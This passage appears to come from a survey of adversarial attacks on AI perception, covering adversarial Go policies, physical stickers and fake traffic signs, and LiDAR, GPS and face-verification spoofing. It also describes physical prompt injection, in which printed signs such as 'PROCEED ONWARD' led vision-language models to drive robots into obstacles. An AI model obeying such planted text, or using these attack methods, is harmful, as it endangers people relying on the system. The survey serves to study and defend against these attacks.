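The models in the image experiments may be fooled only because they are not good enough yet. The board game Go helps test this because the best programs play far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

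The attacking program does not play Go well. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not recognise the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, and the attacker could only make legal moves, so the error lay entirely in how KataGo interpreted an accurate board. KataGo learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself, which made it superb in the positions those games produce. Its opponent in those games had the same blind spot, so it had no reason to steer towards the positions that expose it.

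Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was training KataGo on hand-built positions that showed the trick. The second was repeatedly training an attacker and then training KataGo against it. The third was replacing the network with one of a different architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

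Go is a favourable case for a defender because it has fixed rules, perfect information and a clear definition of winning. This makes the failures more significant, though they are only indirect evidence about vision. They show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that a person can learn to exploit.

### How easily can people be fooled?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested adversarial images on people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, after adding a step that imitates how the eye samples an image. The perturbation budget was large, at 32/255. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a pattern that cut short further processing, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more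 errors on the adversarial pictures than on the originals or on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so lower image quality alone does not explain the effect. The effect was much weaker than on the networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that such pictures fool people only when time is short.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and asked participants to compare two altered versions of one photograph. Participants had to say, for example, which version looked more like a cat, although the photograph showed something else. They chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" reliably more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. This was a small bias in a forced choice, and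 nobody mistook the object in the photograph, such as a vase of flowers, for a cat.

Larger effects on people are possible. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Gaziv and others found in 2023 that perturbations with a small L2 norm can make people misclassify ImageNet photographs, and that this works better if the network used to design them was adversarially trained. This is consistent with the pictures that fooled Bartoldson's own team. The more a network relies on the same visual evidence as people, the more likely an attack on it is to fool people too.

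People can recognise objects under perturbations that ruin an ordinary network's accuracy, so a visual system does not have to fail in this way. This does not prove that a system can be immune, because people have faced only transfer attacks, which use images made to fool some other system. A network's 73.71% under white-box attack is therefore not directly comparable with people's 90%, since a white-box attack uses the target's gradient and nobody can compute that for a person's visual system. It is unknown how well people would do against an attacker who had a precise model of their brains.

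## Do adversarial objects fool machines in the physical world?

Most of the attacks on images described so far change pixel values in a file. An attacker in the street usually has no access to the file and can only change what is in front of the camera, by hanging up a poster, putting stickers on a sign or painting a truck. The camera then produces the pixel values, which differ in every picture.

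### What a printed pattern must survive

Distance is a major obstacle for adversarial objects. Suppose a car's camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide that cover 60 degrees. A stop sign 75 centimetres across is then about 125 pixels wide at 10 metres and 42 at 30 metres. A detail one centimetre wide shrinks from nearly two pixels to about half a pixel, so it blurs into its surroundings. The sign also looks half as wide when seen from 60 degrees to the side. Sun, cloud and headlights change its colours, and a printer can't reproduce every colour in the file. The camera also adjusts the exposure and colour balance and often compresses the picture.

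A faint perturbation of 8/255 is unlikely to survive all this, so physical attacks usually limit the area of the change instead of its strength. The pattern can be as bright as the attacker likes, but it has to fit on the sticker or poster.

To make a pattern that works in many conditions, attackers design it under many simulated ones, a method called *expectation over transformation*. Let p be the pattern, t the answer the attacker wants, and T(p) a picture of the pattern under one random combination of distance, angle, light, blur and background. The attacker solves

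minimise over p: the average over T of L(T(p), t)

where L is the model's loss for the answer t. At each step the attacker draws a batch of random combinations, computes the gradient for each, and changes the pattern in the average direction. Details that help at only one distance tend to cancel out, while details that help in most views add up.

Burbano and colleagues measured how much designing for many views matters, searching over the wording and colours of written signs without using gradients. In their simulation, a drone chose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. A sign designed for one picture made GPT-4o choose the crowded roof 84% of the time in that picture, but only 48% of the time in new ones. A sign designed for many pictures worked 73% of the time in those pictures and 71% in new ones.

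### From stickers to commercial cars

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) showed that many altered photographs still fooled a classifier after they were printed and photographed with a phone. Three well-known demonstrations followed within about two years. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. Brown and colleagues printed a colourful patch that made a classifier report a toaster when the patch was next to another object. Athalye and colleagues, who introduced expectation over transformation, 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

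These researchers chose the AI models they attacked. Wang and colleagues list six papers from 2017 to 2024 in which stickers or posters hid real traffic signs or made false ones appear. Only two included a test on a commercial car, and each of those tests covered a single car model.

Wang and colleagues tested four cars, all from the 2023 or 2024 model years and from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They chose the three published sign-hiding methods that had already transferred between academic models, and rebuilt them because none of the code was public. They designed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one recognising both, so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations of method, detector and function. The researchers drove past each sign three times, at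 5 miles an hour, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it hid the stop sign in all three runs. Both successes were against the same car, and none of the attacks hid a speed-limit sign from it. The overall success rate was 2 in 30, or 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. The reported rates were also a poor predictor of which attacks would work. One of the two successes came from a 2018 method with a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%. A 2022 method with a reported rate of 89.8% had fooled a commercial car in its original test, but it failed on all four cars here.

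Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success. An attack that works in a fifth of runs would still fail all three about half the time. But 84 failures in 84 runs would be very surprising if most of the attacks worked that often.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues think that much of the difference comes from the cars' memory, which keeps a recognised sign until the car has passed it. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every trial, although ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds.

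The earlier calculation with five chances extends to any number m of independent moments when the car could store a sign. If the attack works at each with probability x, then

probability of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

probability of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

Suppose the car checks for signs at 20 independent moments. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each moment has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of hiding it throughout. A false sign that the car has a 10% chance of detecting at each moment has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of getting into its memory. For a 50% chance of success overall, an attacker needs a 96.6% chance at each moment to hide a sign, but only 3.4% to insert a false one.

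Real moments are not independent, because successive pictures look much alike. If they were identical, the hiding attack would work 90% of the time and the false sign 10% of the time, so the memory would make no difference. The truth lies somewhere in between, and it depends on how much the attack's success varies during the approach. Wang and colleagues measured this outdoors for the three hiding methods, using the detectors that each method had originally targeted. The table gives the share of pictures in which the detector missed the stop sign, and the estimated chance of hiding it from a car with a memory, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 miles an hour:

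| Distance | 2018 method | 2019 method | 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach, with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The 2018 method almost always hides the sign beyond 20 metres, but a car that detects it clearly at 8 metres will retain that detection. Expectation over transformation seems badly suited to hiding signs because it optimizes a pattern for average success, while a hiding attack's success depends on the distance at which it works worst.

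The 2019 paper also included a method for making false stop signs. On the detector it was designed for, this method worked in about a third as many pictures as the hiding method. But with memory taken into account, its estimated success rate was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding. On six unfamiliar detectors, the estimates were 64.2% for false signs and 12.4% for hiding.

Memory can't be the whole explanation for the results on real cars. The car that failed to detect stop signs has a memory, and the one car without a memory resisted all six attacks. The scoring may account for part of that car's resistance, because an attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign at any time before passing it. Poor transfer to the cars' unknown models probably matters too. The slow driving may also have helped, because a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an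 hour, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30. This gave the cars about six times as many chances to detect each sign as they would have in normal traffic.

### Newer fake signs

The arithmetic suggests that attackers should make false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with this approach, using a text-to-image model, which draws pictures from a written description. The method repeatedly adjusts the drawing so that a public detector becomes more confident that it shows a particular sign. It also penalises features that people would recognise, such as the word "STOP". The resulting images, some of which contain pandas, look more like street art or logos than traffic signs.

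The researchers drove two commercial cars past the printed pictures, ten times for each arrangement. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour or a warning about children crossing. After each run they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so earlier successes did not inflate the figure. The 97% is still only loosely comparable with the 6.67%, because the cars, the signs and the attacks all differed.

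Better transfer between detectors also contributed. In digital tests on eight detectors, the new false stop signs worked 82.7% of the time on average. Those from the 2019 paper worked 98.6% of the time on the detector used to design them, but only 17.0% on average. Outdoors, the new stop signs fooled detectors in 85.4% of pictures in sunshine and 47.8% at night, while the false speed limits fooled them in more than 96% of pictures in all conditions.

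Only 21% of 121 participants thought that the pictures contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The camera recorded the picture accurately and most people were not misled, so the fault lies mostly in the detector's interpretation. When Ma and colleagues left the word "STOP" out of the design in a further experiment, people recognised a stop sign in 19% of the pictures and the detector in 82%. This suggests that people and machines disagree because people rely on the word, while detectors rely on shape and colour.

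A false sign that only appears on a car's dashboard display is less serious than one that makes the car brake. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs but never for the older false signs. It detected one of the older signs only at close range, too late to affect its driving.

### Signs that robots read

Robots that use vision-language models can read text, so an attacker can try to mislead them by writing on a sign. Burbano and colleagues tested this with a small robot car while another car blocked its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly directed the car to continue in 4% of cases. With a printed sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD", it did so in 88% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when it stood to the side. For InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with the sign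 on the obstacle and 42% with it to the side.

GPT-4o's explanations mention a possible collision, then conclude from the sign that moving forward is safe. If these explanations reflect how the model reached its decision, the sign both gave the model an order and caused it to believe something false about the road.

The wording of a sign matters more than its appearance. In the drone-landing test, signs with badly chosen words in carefully optimised colours succeeded 6% of the time, while signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time. Combining well-chosen words with optimised colours raised the rate to 73%. In another test, a simulated drone was looking for a Santa Cruz police car. When the researchers added "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" to a civilian sports car, GPT-4o picked the wrong car in 91% of new pictures. Here the text served as evidence rather than as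 a command, and it might have misled a hurried person as well.

Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new pictures to its better reading. If so, greater capability made the attack easier, because a model that can't make out a sign can't obey it. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, separate the two steps. They placed 20 different notes in front of a robot that sorts objects, including notes that redefined the task and notes that claimed authority. The planning model's written reasoning almost always mentioned the note when the attack worked, but it often mentioned the note and did the right thing anyway. Roughly, then,

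probability of compromise = probability of noticing the note × probability of obeying it once noticed

A model that notices 90% of notes and obeys half of those is compromised as often as one that notices half and obeys 90% of those. The second model would be compromised more often if it got better at reading notes, but better judgement about whom to obey would help both models. Samarakoon and colleagues found that models differ substantially in how often they notice notes and how often they obey the ones they notice.

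Written signs also work well under physical conditions, presumably because people design letters to be legible. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), attacks using text on everyday objects such as bags, books and posters succeeded more than 80% of the time on every model tested, and between 55% and 97% of the time at night. Longer distances required larger letters. Comparing several sensors would not help much against such a sign, because the sign is physically present.

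### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs showed Russian military trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls painted over their dark green, including the wheels. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, compares them to First World War warships, whose "dazzle" patterns made it hard for submarine crews to judge range and course. The new patterns appear intended to confuse the image recognition that helps Ukrainian drones find trucks far behind the front. Russia had earlier laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

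The stripes probably work differently from the adversarial patterns on traffic signs, since nothing suggests that the painters optimised them against a particular model. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes a truck unlike the pictures a classifier was trained on. Larger models generally handle unusual pictures better, and engineers can retrain a classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks. Humphreys therefore expects any one pattern to work only briefly, after which the Russians can change the paint and the cycle starts again.

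It is unclear whether the paint has saved any trucks. Ukrainian drone operators dismiss it as a visual trick with no real effect on the fighting, according to ta3's *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026), a Slovak television report, though they would be unlikely to admit it if the paint helped the other side. There are other good reasons to doubt that it works. People still fly most battlefield drones remotely, and a striped truck is more conspicuous to them than a green one. Newdick adds that the pattern may not affect infrared cameras, and that a drone could learn to look for stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

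Evidence about decoys is no stronger. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes cheap Russian drones that draw expensive missiles, but these drones imitate an armed drone's radar signature, not its appearance to a camera. Maurin fought in Ukraine and founded a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in promoting them. Yet he calls the effect of decoys on automated classifiers his proposal, "not an observed result".

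## How can a sensor be made to report something that is not there?

In a sensor attack, also called *spoofing*, the attacker makes the sensor itself output a false measurement, whereas posters, stickers and painted trucks leave the camera working normally. Some attackers send the kind of signal the sensor was built to receive, such as laser light for a LiDAR. Others use a signal that the sensor should ignore but doesn't. An attacker with access to the device can instead replace the sensor's output before the model receives it, which is called *data substitution*.

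### Signals the sensor should ignore

In most sensors, a transducer, such as the thin diaphragm of a microphone, turns a physical stimulus into a weak voltage. Amplifiers and filters strengthen and clean the voltage, and a converter samples it to produce numbers. Xiao and colleagues call a sensor's intended response *in-band* and trace unintended, out-of-band responses to imperfections in these parts. The attack signal may be the kind of energy the sensor is built to measure, but too strong or too high in frequency, or it may be a different kind, such as light shining on a microphone.

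*Saturation* is the simplest case. Every component in a sensor has a maximum output, so all inputs above a certain strength produce the same number. A bright laser can turn part of a camera's picture fully white, hiding whatever was there. Saturation usually only blinds a sensor, but it can also create a false reading. Suppose a voltage swings evenly between −1 and 1, averaging zero. If an amplifier cuts off everything above 0.5, the average becomes negative, and a motion sensor may report a steady movement that isn't happening.

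*Nonlinearity* can turn inaudible sound into audible sound. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input x by a constant, but a real one outputs something closer to

a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …

Suppose x contains two ultrasonic tones, of 40,000 and 41,000 hertz. Squaring their sum multiplies the tones together, and by a standard identity

2 × sin(A) × sin(B) = cos(A − B) − cos(A + B)

The term with A − B is a tone of 1,000 hertz, which is audible in the recording even though people in the room hear nothing. Varying the ultrasound in the right way can produce recorded speech by the same mechanism, and researchers have done this from about 20 metres away.

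*Aliasing* happens when the converter samples a signal too slowly to follow it. The measured frequency is then

f_measured = |f − k × f_s|

where f is the true frequency, f_s is the number of samples per second, and k is f ÷ f_s rounded to the nearest whole number. If a sensor samples 1,000 times a second and the vibration has a frequency of 1,010 hertz, k is 1 and the sensor reads |1,010 − 1,000| = 10 hertz. Between samples the vibration completes 1.01 cycles, so each sample catches it a hundredth of a cycle further on. After 100 samples, or a tenth of a second, the numbers have gone through one full cycle. A real vibration of 10 hertz could produce exactly the same numbers, so no software could tell the two apart from these samples alone. Engineers place a filter before the converter to remove high frequencies, but real filters only weaken them.

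*Resonance* affects the motion sensors in phones and drones, which contain tiny moving structures. Sound close to a structure's natural frequency makes it swing strongly, as well-timed pushes do to a playground swing. Researchers have achieved this from up to 7.7 metres away. Aliasing can then make the swing look slow. Drone flight controllers are immune to most false oscillations faster than 5 hertz, so the 10-hertz signal in the example would have little effect on them, but a vibration of 1,001 hertz would read as 1 hertz, which is slow enough that it could affect them. Feedback can make the error worse, because a stabiliser that receives false motion data corrects for movements that aren't happening and so shakes the device it should keep still.

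Wires inside a sensor can also act as antennas. They pick up radio waves best when their length is about a quarter of the wavelength, so a 10-centimetre wire responds most strongly at around 750 megahertz. The wave induces a voltage in the wire, which adds to the sensor's genuine voltage. These attacks generally work only at short range, and much of the equipment is bulky and expensive.

Light can move a microphone's diaphragm by heating it. If a laser's brightness varies in the same way as the sound pressure of a spoken command, the microphone outputs the command. The longest demonstration covered 25 metres, but at such distances the laser usually needs a fixed mount to stay on target.

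Better software can sometimes keep a false measurement from producing the false belief that the attacker wants. Xiao and colleagues note that a recorded command injected by ultrasound does not easily get past a system that checks who is speaking. However, attackers can tune the signal to the software.

### False echoes

LiDAR spoofing needs no such side effect, because the attacker sends the kind of light the LiDAR was built to detect. Xiao and colleagues therefore class it as in-band. An ordinary receiver accepts any suitable pulse that arrives while it is waiting for an echo, and calculates a distance from the delay.

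To create a ghost object, an attacker can record the LiDAR's pulses and send them back. This relay method cannot make the ghost appear closer than the attacker. If the attacker stands 50 metres from the car, light takes 333 nanoseconds to travel there and back, so the ghost appears at 50 metres or more. An echo from 20 metres would arrive after 133 nanoseconds, before the LiDAR's pulse has reached the attacker. To place a ghost there, the attacker must predict when the LiDAR will fire and in which direction. This was possible with older models because they scanned in a fixed pattern.

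Forged points can also cause a vehicle to miscalculate its position. Many robots locate themselves by matching the point cloud to a map they build as they move. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that disrupts this matching in many kinds of surroundings, but it too assumes the attacker knows the scan pattern.

An attacker can also make a real object disappear, though this seems harder because the attacker can only add light. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that exploits two ordinary rules. By default, many LiDARs report only the strongest echo in each direction, and driving software discards points very close to the sensor, typically within a metre, on the assumption that they aren't obstacles. The attacker sends a strong false echo that seems to come from within that zone. The LiDAR reports it instead of a pedestrian's echo, and the software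 discards it before the object detector runs, so the detector receives no points from that direction. In a test with a car moving at 5 kilometres an hour, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Newer LiDARs have two features that hinder these attacks, though manufacturers added them to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another.

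*Random timing* varies when each pulse leaves. If a pulse leaves 100 nanoseconds earlier than the attacker predicted, the false point appears 15 metres too far away. The error differs from point to point, so a false wall becomes a scatter of dots. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine LiDAR models. The three from 2016 and 2017 lack random timing, but five of the six newer ones have it.

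An attacker can still flood the receiver with pulses without predicting anything. A LiDAR that measures up to 150 metres waits 1,000 nanoseconds for each echo. If the attacker sends a strong pulse at least that often, almost every measurement contains a false pulse, and the points belonging to a pedestrian scatter at random. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the resulting point cloud contains almost no information for recovering the original scene.

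This is closer to blinding the LiDAR than to forging a convincing scene, since a perfect interpreter would recognise the scatter as interference. But an ordinary object detector may report no pedestrian, and a car that takes this to mean the road is clear has a false belief.

*Pulse fingerprinting* makes flooding harder. The LiDAR sends two pulses for each measurement and keeps changing the interval between them. It might use 300 nanoseconds for one pair and 480 for the next, and it accepts an echo only if the interval matches. Flooding can still produce a match by chance. Let T be the error in the interval that the LiDAR tolerates, and let A be the time between attack pulses. In the ideal case,

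probability of a match = T ÷ A, or 1 if A is shorter than T

With a tolerance of 50 nanoseconds, the probability is 5% if the laser fires an attack pulse every 1,000 nanoseconds and 100% if it fires one every 50. But firing that often overheats the laser and weakens its pulses, which must be stronger than the real echoes.

### A car at 60 kilometres an hour

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) presented a way around this limit. The attack raises the laser's pulse rate only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, so the laser can cool the rest of the time. In indoor tests on two LiDARs with fingerprinting, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points in the targeted area, while the new attack removed 96% from one LiDAR and all of them from the other.

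Sato and colleagues also tested whether spoofing works on a fast-moving car, since earlier tests had gone no faster than 5 kilometres an hour. Much of the difficulty is in aiming, because an error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres at 100 metres. A roadside device automatically tracked the LiDAR by the infrared light that the LiDAR emits. On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device, or 100 metres from the pedestrian. The researchers ran the test four times at each of six speeds.

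The table shows how often the attack succeeded at 60 kilometres an hour and how often the object detector found the pedestrian without an attack. The LiDAR without fingerprinting faced ordinary flooding, and the LiDAR with fingerprinting faced the new attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: attack success | No fingerprinting: normal detection | Fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: normal detection |
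|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

A car at this speed needs about 20 metres to brake. Without fingerprinting, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was that close. The car takes three seconds to go from 70 metres away to 20 metres away, so the attack hid the pedestrian for long enough to matter. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack.

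The results for the LiDAR with fingerprinting are harder to interpret because, between 10 and 40 metres, the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time even without an attack. Some of the attack's apparent successes may therefore have been ordinary misses. Its success rate fell to 50% at 20 to 30 metres, mainly because the device sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light, which it needed for timing.

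Software was not driving the vehicle in these runs. For a complete test, Sato and colleagues used a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, with an older LiDAR that scans in a fixed pattern. Normally the vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at 5 kilometres an hour. In another test at 15 kilometres an hour, it stopped in front of a ghost wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. The experiments show that spoofing can hide a pedestrian from a fast-moving LiDAR and can make a slow self-driving vehicle crash, but no test combined the two.

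The conditions also favoured the attacker. The road was straight and flat, and the researchers knew the height of the LiDAR in advance, so the device only had to aim from side to side. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires precise aim, tight timing and constant contact with the sensor. Faking an object doesn't have to be sustained for as long as hiding one. Sato and colleagues point out that a ghost wall may cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few frames. At 60 kilometres an hour, they injected an average of about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 metres.

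### What a stronger fingerprint costs

A longer or more complicated pattern of LiDAR pulses would be harder to match by accident, which would make authentication stronger. Sato and colleagues argue that manufacturers have good reason to keep the pattern simple. Doubling the number of pulses at the same strength doubles the average laser power, which may harm people's eyes. Weaker pulses would avoid this, but their echoes from distant objects would be too faint to detect.

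Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, found a way to make the fingerprint more informative without adding pulses. Their LiDAR chip varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the interval. For each measurement, the LiDAR chooses an interval Δt and a strength ratio r, and accepts an echo only if

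|measured interval − Δt| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − r| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the permitted errors. The ratio survives the journey because both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their light. If the pulses leave with strengths of 5 and 3 and only a thousandth of the light returns, the ratio is still 5 to 3. Flooding with pulses of equal strength may match the interval, but it won't match the ratio.

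In an indoor test with a pedestrian at 40 metres, flooding destroyed every measurement when the defence was off. With the defence on, 73% survived, enough for the pedestrian to reappear in the point cloud. This result is early because the researchers scanned the scene twice, at two laser strengths, and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards, so the chip has not yet run it in real time. They tested only ordinary flooding, not the stronger attack of Sato and colleagues. Stopping a relay attack would also require another defence, because a copied pair of pulses has the right interval and ratio, though a relay attack still could not place a ghost closer than the attacker.

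### False positions at sea

GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. Civilian signals also generally carry no proof of where they came from. *Spoofing* replaces the real signals with counterfeits, so the receiver still reports a position, but the wrong one. This differs from *jamming*, which blocks the signals with noise and leaves the receiver without a position.

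The receiver's way of correcting its clock helps to explain why one transmitter can deceive many ships at once. Let dᵢ(x) be the distance from satellite i to a receiver at position x. Because the receiver's clock is wrong by some amount b, the distance it measures is

dᵢ(x) + c × b

where c is the speed of light. A spoofer sends imitations of several satellites, timed for a false position x\*. These signals take an extra time t to reach the ship, but t is the same for all of them, so the receiver measures

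dᵢ(x\*) + c × (b + t)

The receiver solves these equations for its position and its clock error. It gets x\* as its position and treats t as part of the clock error. Ships in different places have different values of t, but they all calculate the same x\*. If the spoofer moves x\* in a circle, they all appear to sail in that circle.

Large ships broadcast the position their receivers calculate, so outside observers can see the effect. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) analysed these broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for ships that seemed to travel faster than 60 knots, cross land, or jump more than five kilometres from their expected course. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of the positions in half an hour were implausible, then looked for places where this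 happened to many unrelated ships.

An analysis of ships' broadcasts found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles, and in the Red Sea they appeared to jump onto straight lines. The episodes totaled more than 31,000 hours but involved only 2,663 vessels, fewer than one in a hundred. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses brief episodes and small displacements. The broadcasts also don't show who was transmitting or why.

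In May 2025 the 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground at one of these hotspots, in the Red Sea, and stayed there for more than five weeks. The grounding was attributed to spoofing. Raymaker and colleagues found the same false tracks at the same place in January of that year. They also detected persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war, when GPS interference spread across the Persian Gulf.

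*SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which also uses ships' broadcasts, found recurring patterns in the Baltic, including near Kaliningrad. It also flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be faults in the data, so an odd track alone is weak evidence of spoofing. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe interference that affected ships approaching the Port of Long Beach on 29 January 2026. "Interference" includes jamming as well as spoofing, but the case shows that the problem also occurs outside war zones. By October, the UK government was advising mariners to plan for disruption and practise using alternatives, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

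Self-driving cars combine GPS with LiDAR and motion sensors, which makes a false GPS position less harmful. But Xiao and colleagues cite research in which GPS dominated the combined estimate whenever the other two sensors were uncertain. A spoofed signal could then control the car's estimate of its position.

### Replacing the camera's output

An attacker who controls the device doesn't need to aim anything at the sensor. Banks and online shops often identify customers remotely by asking them to show their face to a phone or computer. A *presentation attack* puts something false in front of the camera, such as a mask or a picture on a screen. In an *injection attack*, a form of data substitution, software inserts false video between the camera and the checking system. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* explains that it then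 makes no difference whether the face in front of the camera is real.

The usual tool is a *virtual camera*, a program that other software treats as a physical camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two ways to use it. The attacker can play prepared images or video, or use software to swap another face onto their own in live video from a real camera. The second method lets them respond to instructions during the check.

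Many face checks ask the customer to nod or blink, because a photograph can't. 凤凰网's *能点头会眨眼却不是真人，谁在帮AI深度伪造“假人脸”通过验证？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Hangzhou court case in which two men got past such a check on a shopping platform. They obtained other people's photographs, phone numbers and identity details and used AI to make videos of the faces nodding and blinking. When the platform asked for the phone's camera, a virtual camera app supplied the videos instead. The faces moved as required, and the check did not establish that a camera had just filmed them. The men took over accounts and sold the delivery addresses and shopping-cart data they found.

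A better check of the video might have stopped them. An employee of a large bank told the reporters that banks also examine image noise, lighting, texture and depth. If a false video were identical to a genuine one, the system would need evidence from outside the video, such as a code sent to the customer's phone or proof that the data came from a real camera.

Injection has also become easier. According to 凤凰网, such attacks once required a professional team, whereas open-source tools and one phone are now enough. Okunytė (2026), in *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems*, reports the discovery of a ready-made kit that presents fake photos and videos as a live camera feed. ("KYC", or "know your customer", refers to identity checks by banks and similar firms.)

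Face swapping during a live call is riskier for the attacker because the software has to succeed in every frame. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes a man whom Spanish police accuse of 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people to obtain digital certificates, which legally prove identity online. He allegedly used software to swap his face and held up forged documents under special lighting that imitated their security features. The software failed for a moment, and the checkers saw his real face. The camera recorded the forged documents accurately, but the software altered the image of his face after the camera had recorded it. Such cases reach the news because something went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often these attacks succeed.

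## Can a system recognise an adversarial image as one?

A robust classifier has to name the object in a picture despite the attacker's changes. A *detector* seems to have an easier task, because it only has to notice that someone has altered the picture so that the system can refuse to classify it. Robust accuracy has risen slowly, so many researchers have turned to detection.

Rejecting an adversarial image is not always enough. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) point out in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that a car that discards an altered picture of a stop sign still fails to stop at the line. Stopping after every detection is also dangerous, because the altered sign may have been a speed limit. A detector usually computes a score for each picture and rejects those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms,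 in which genuine pictures are rejected. If a detector rejects 5% of genuine pictures, a camera that takes thirty pictures a second will lose one or two every second.

### What detectors look for

Some detectors are a second classifier, trained to separate genuine pictures from adversarial ones. A variant gives the original network one extra class, "adversarial".

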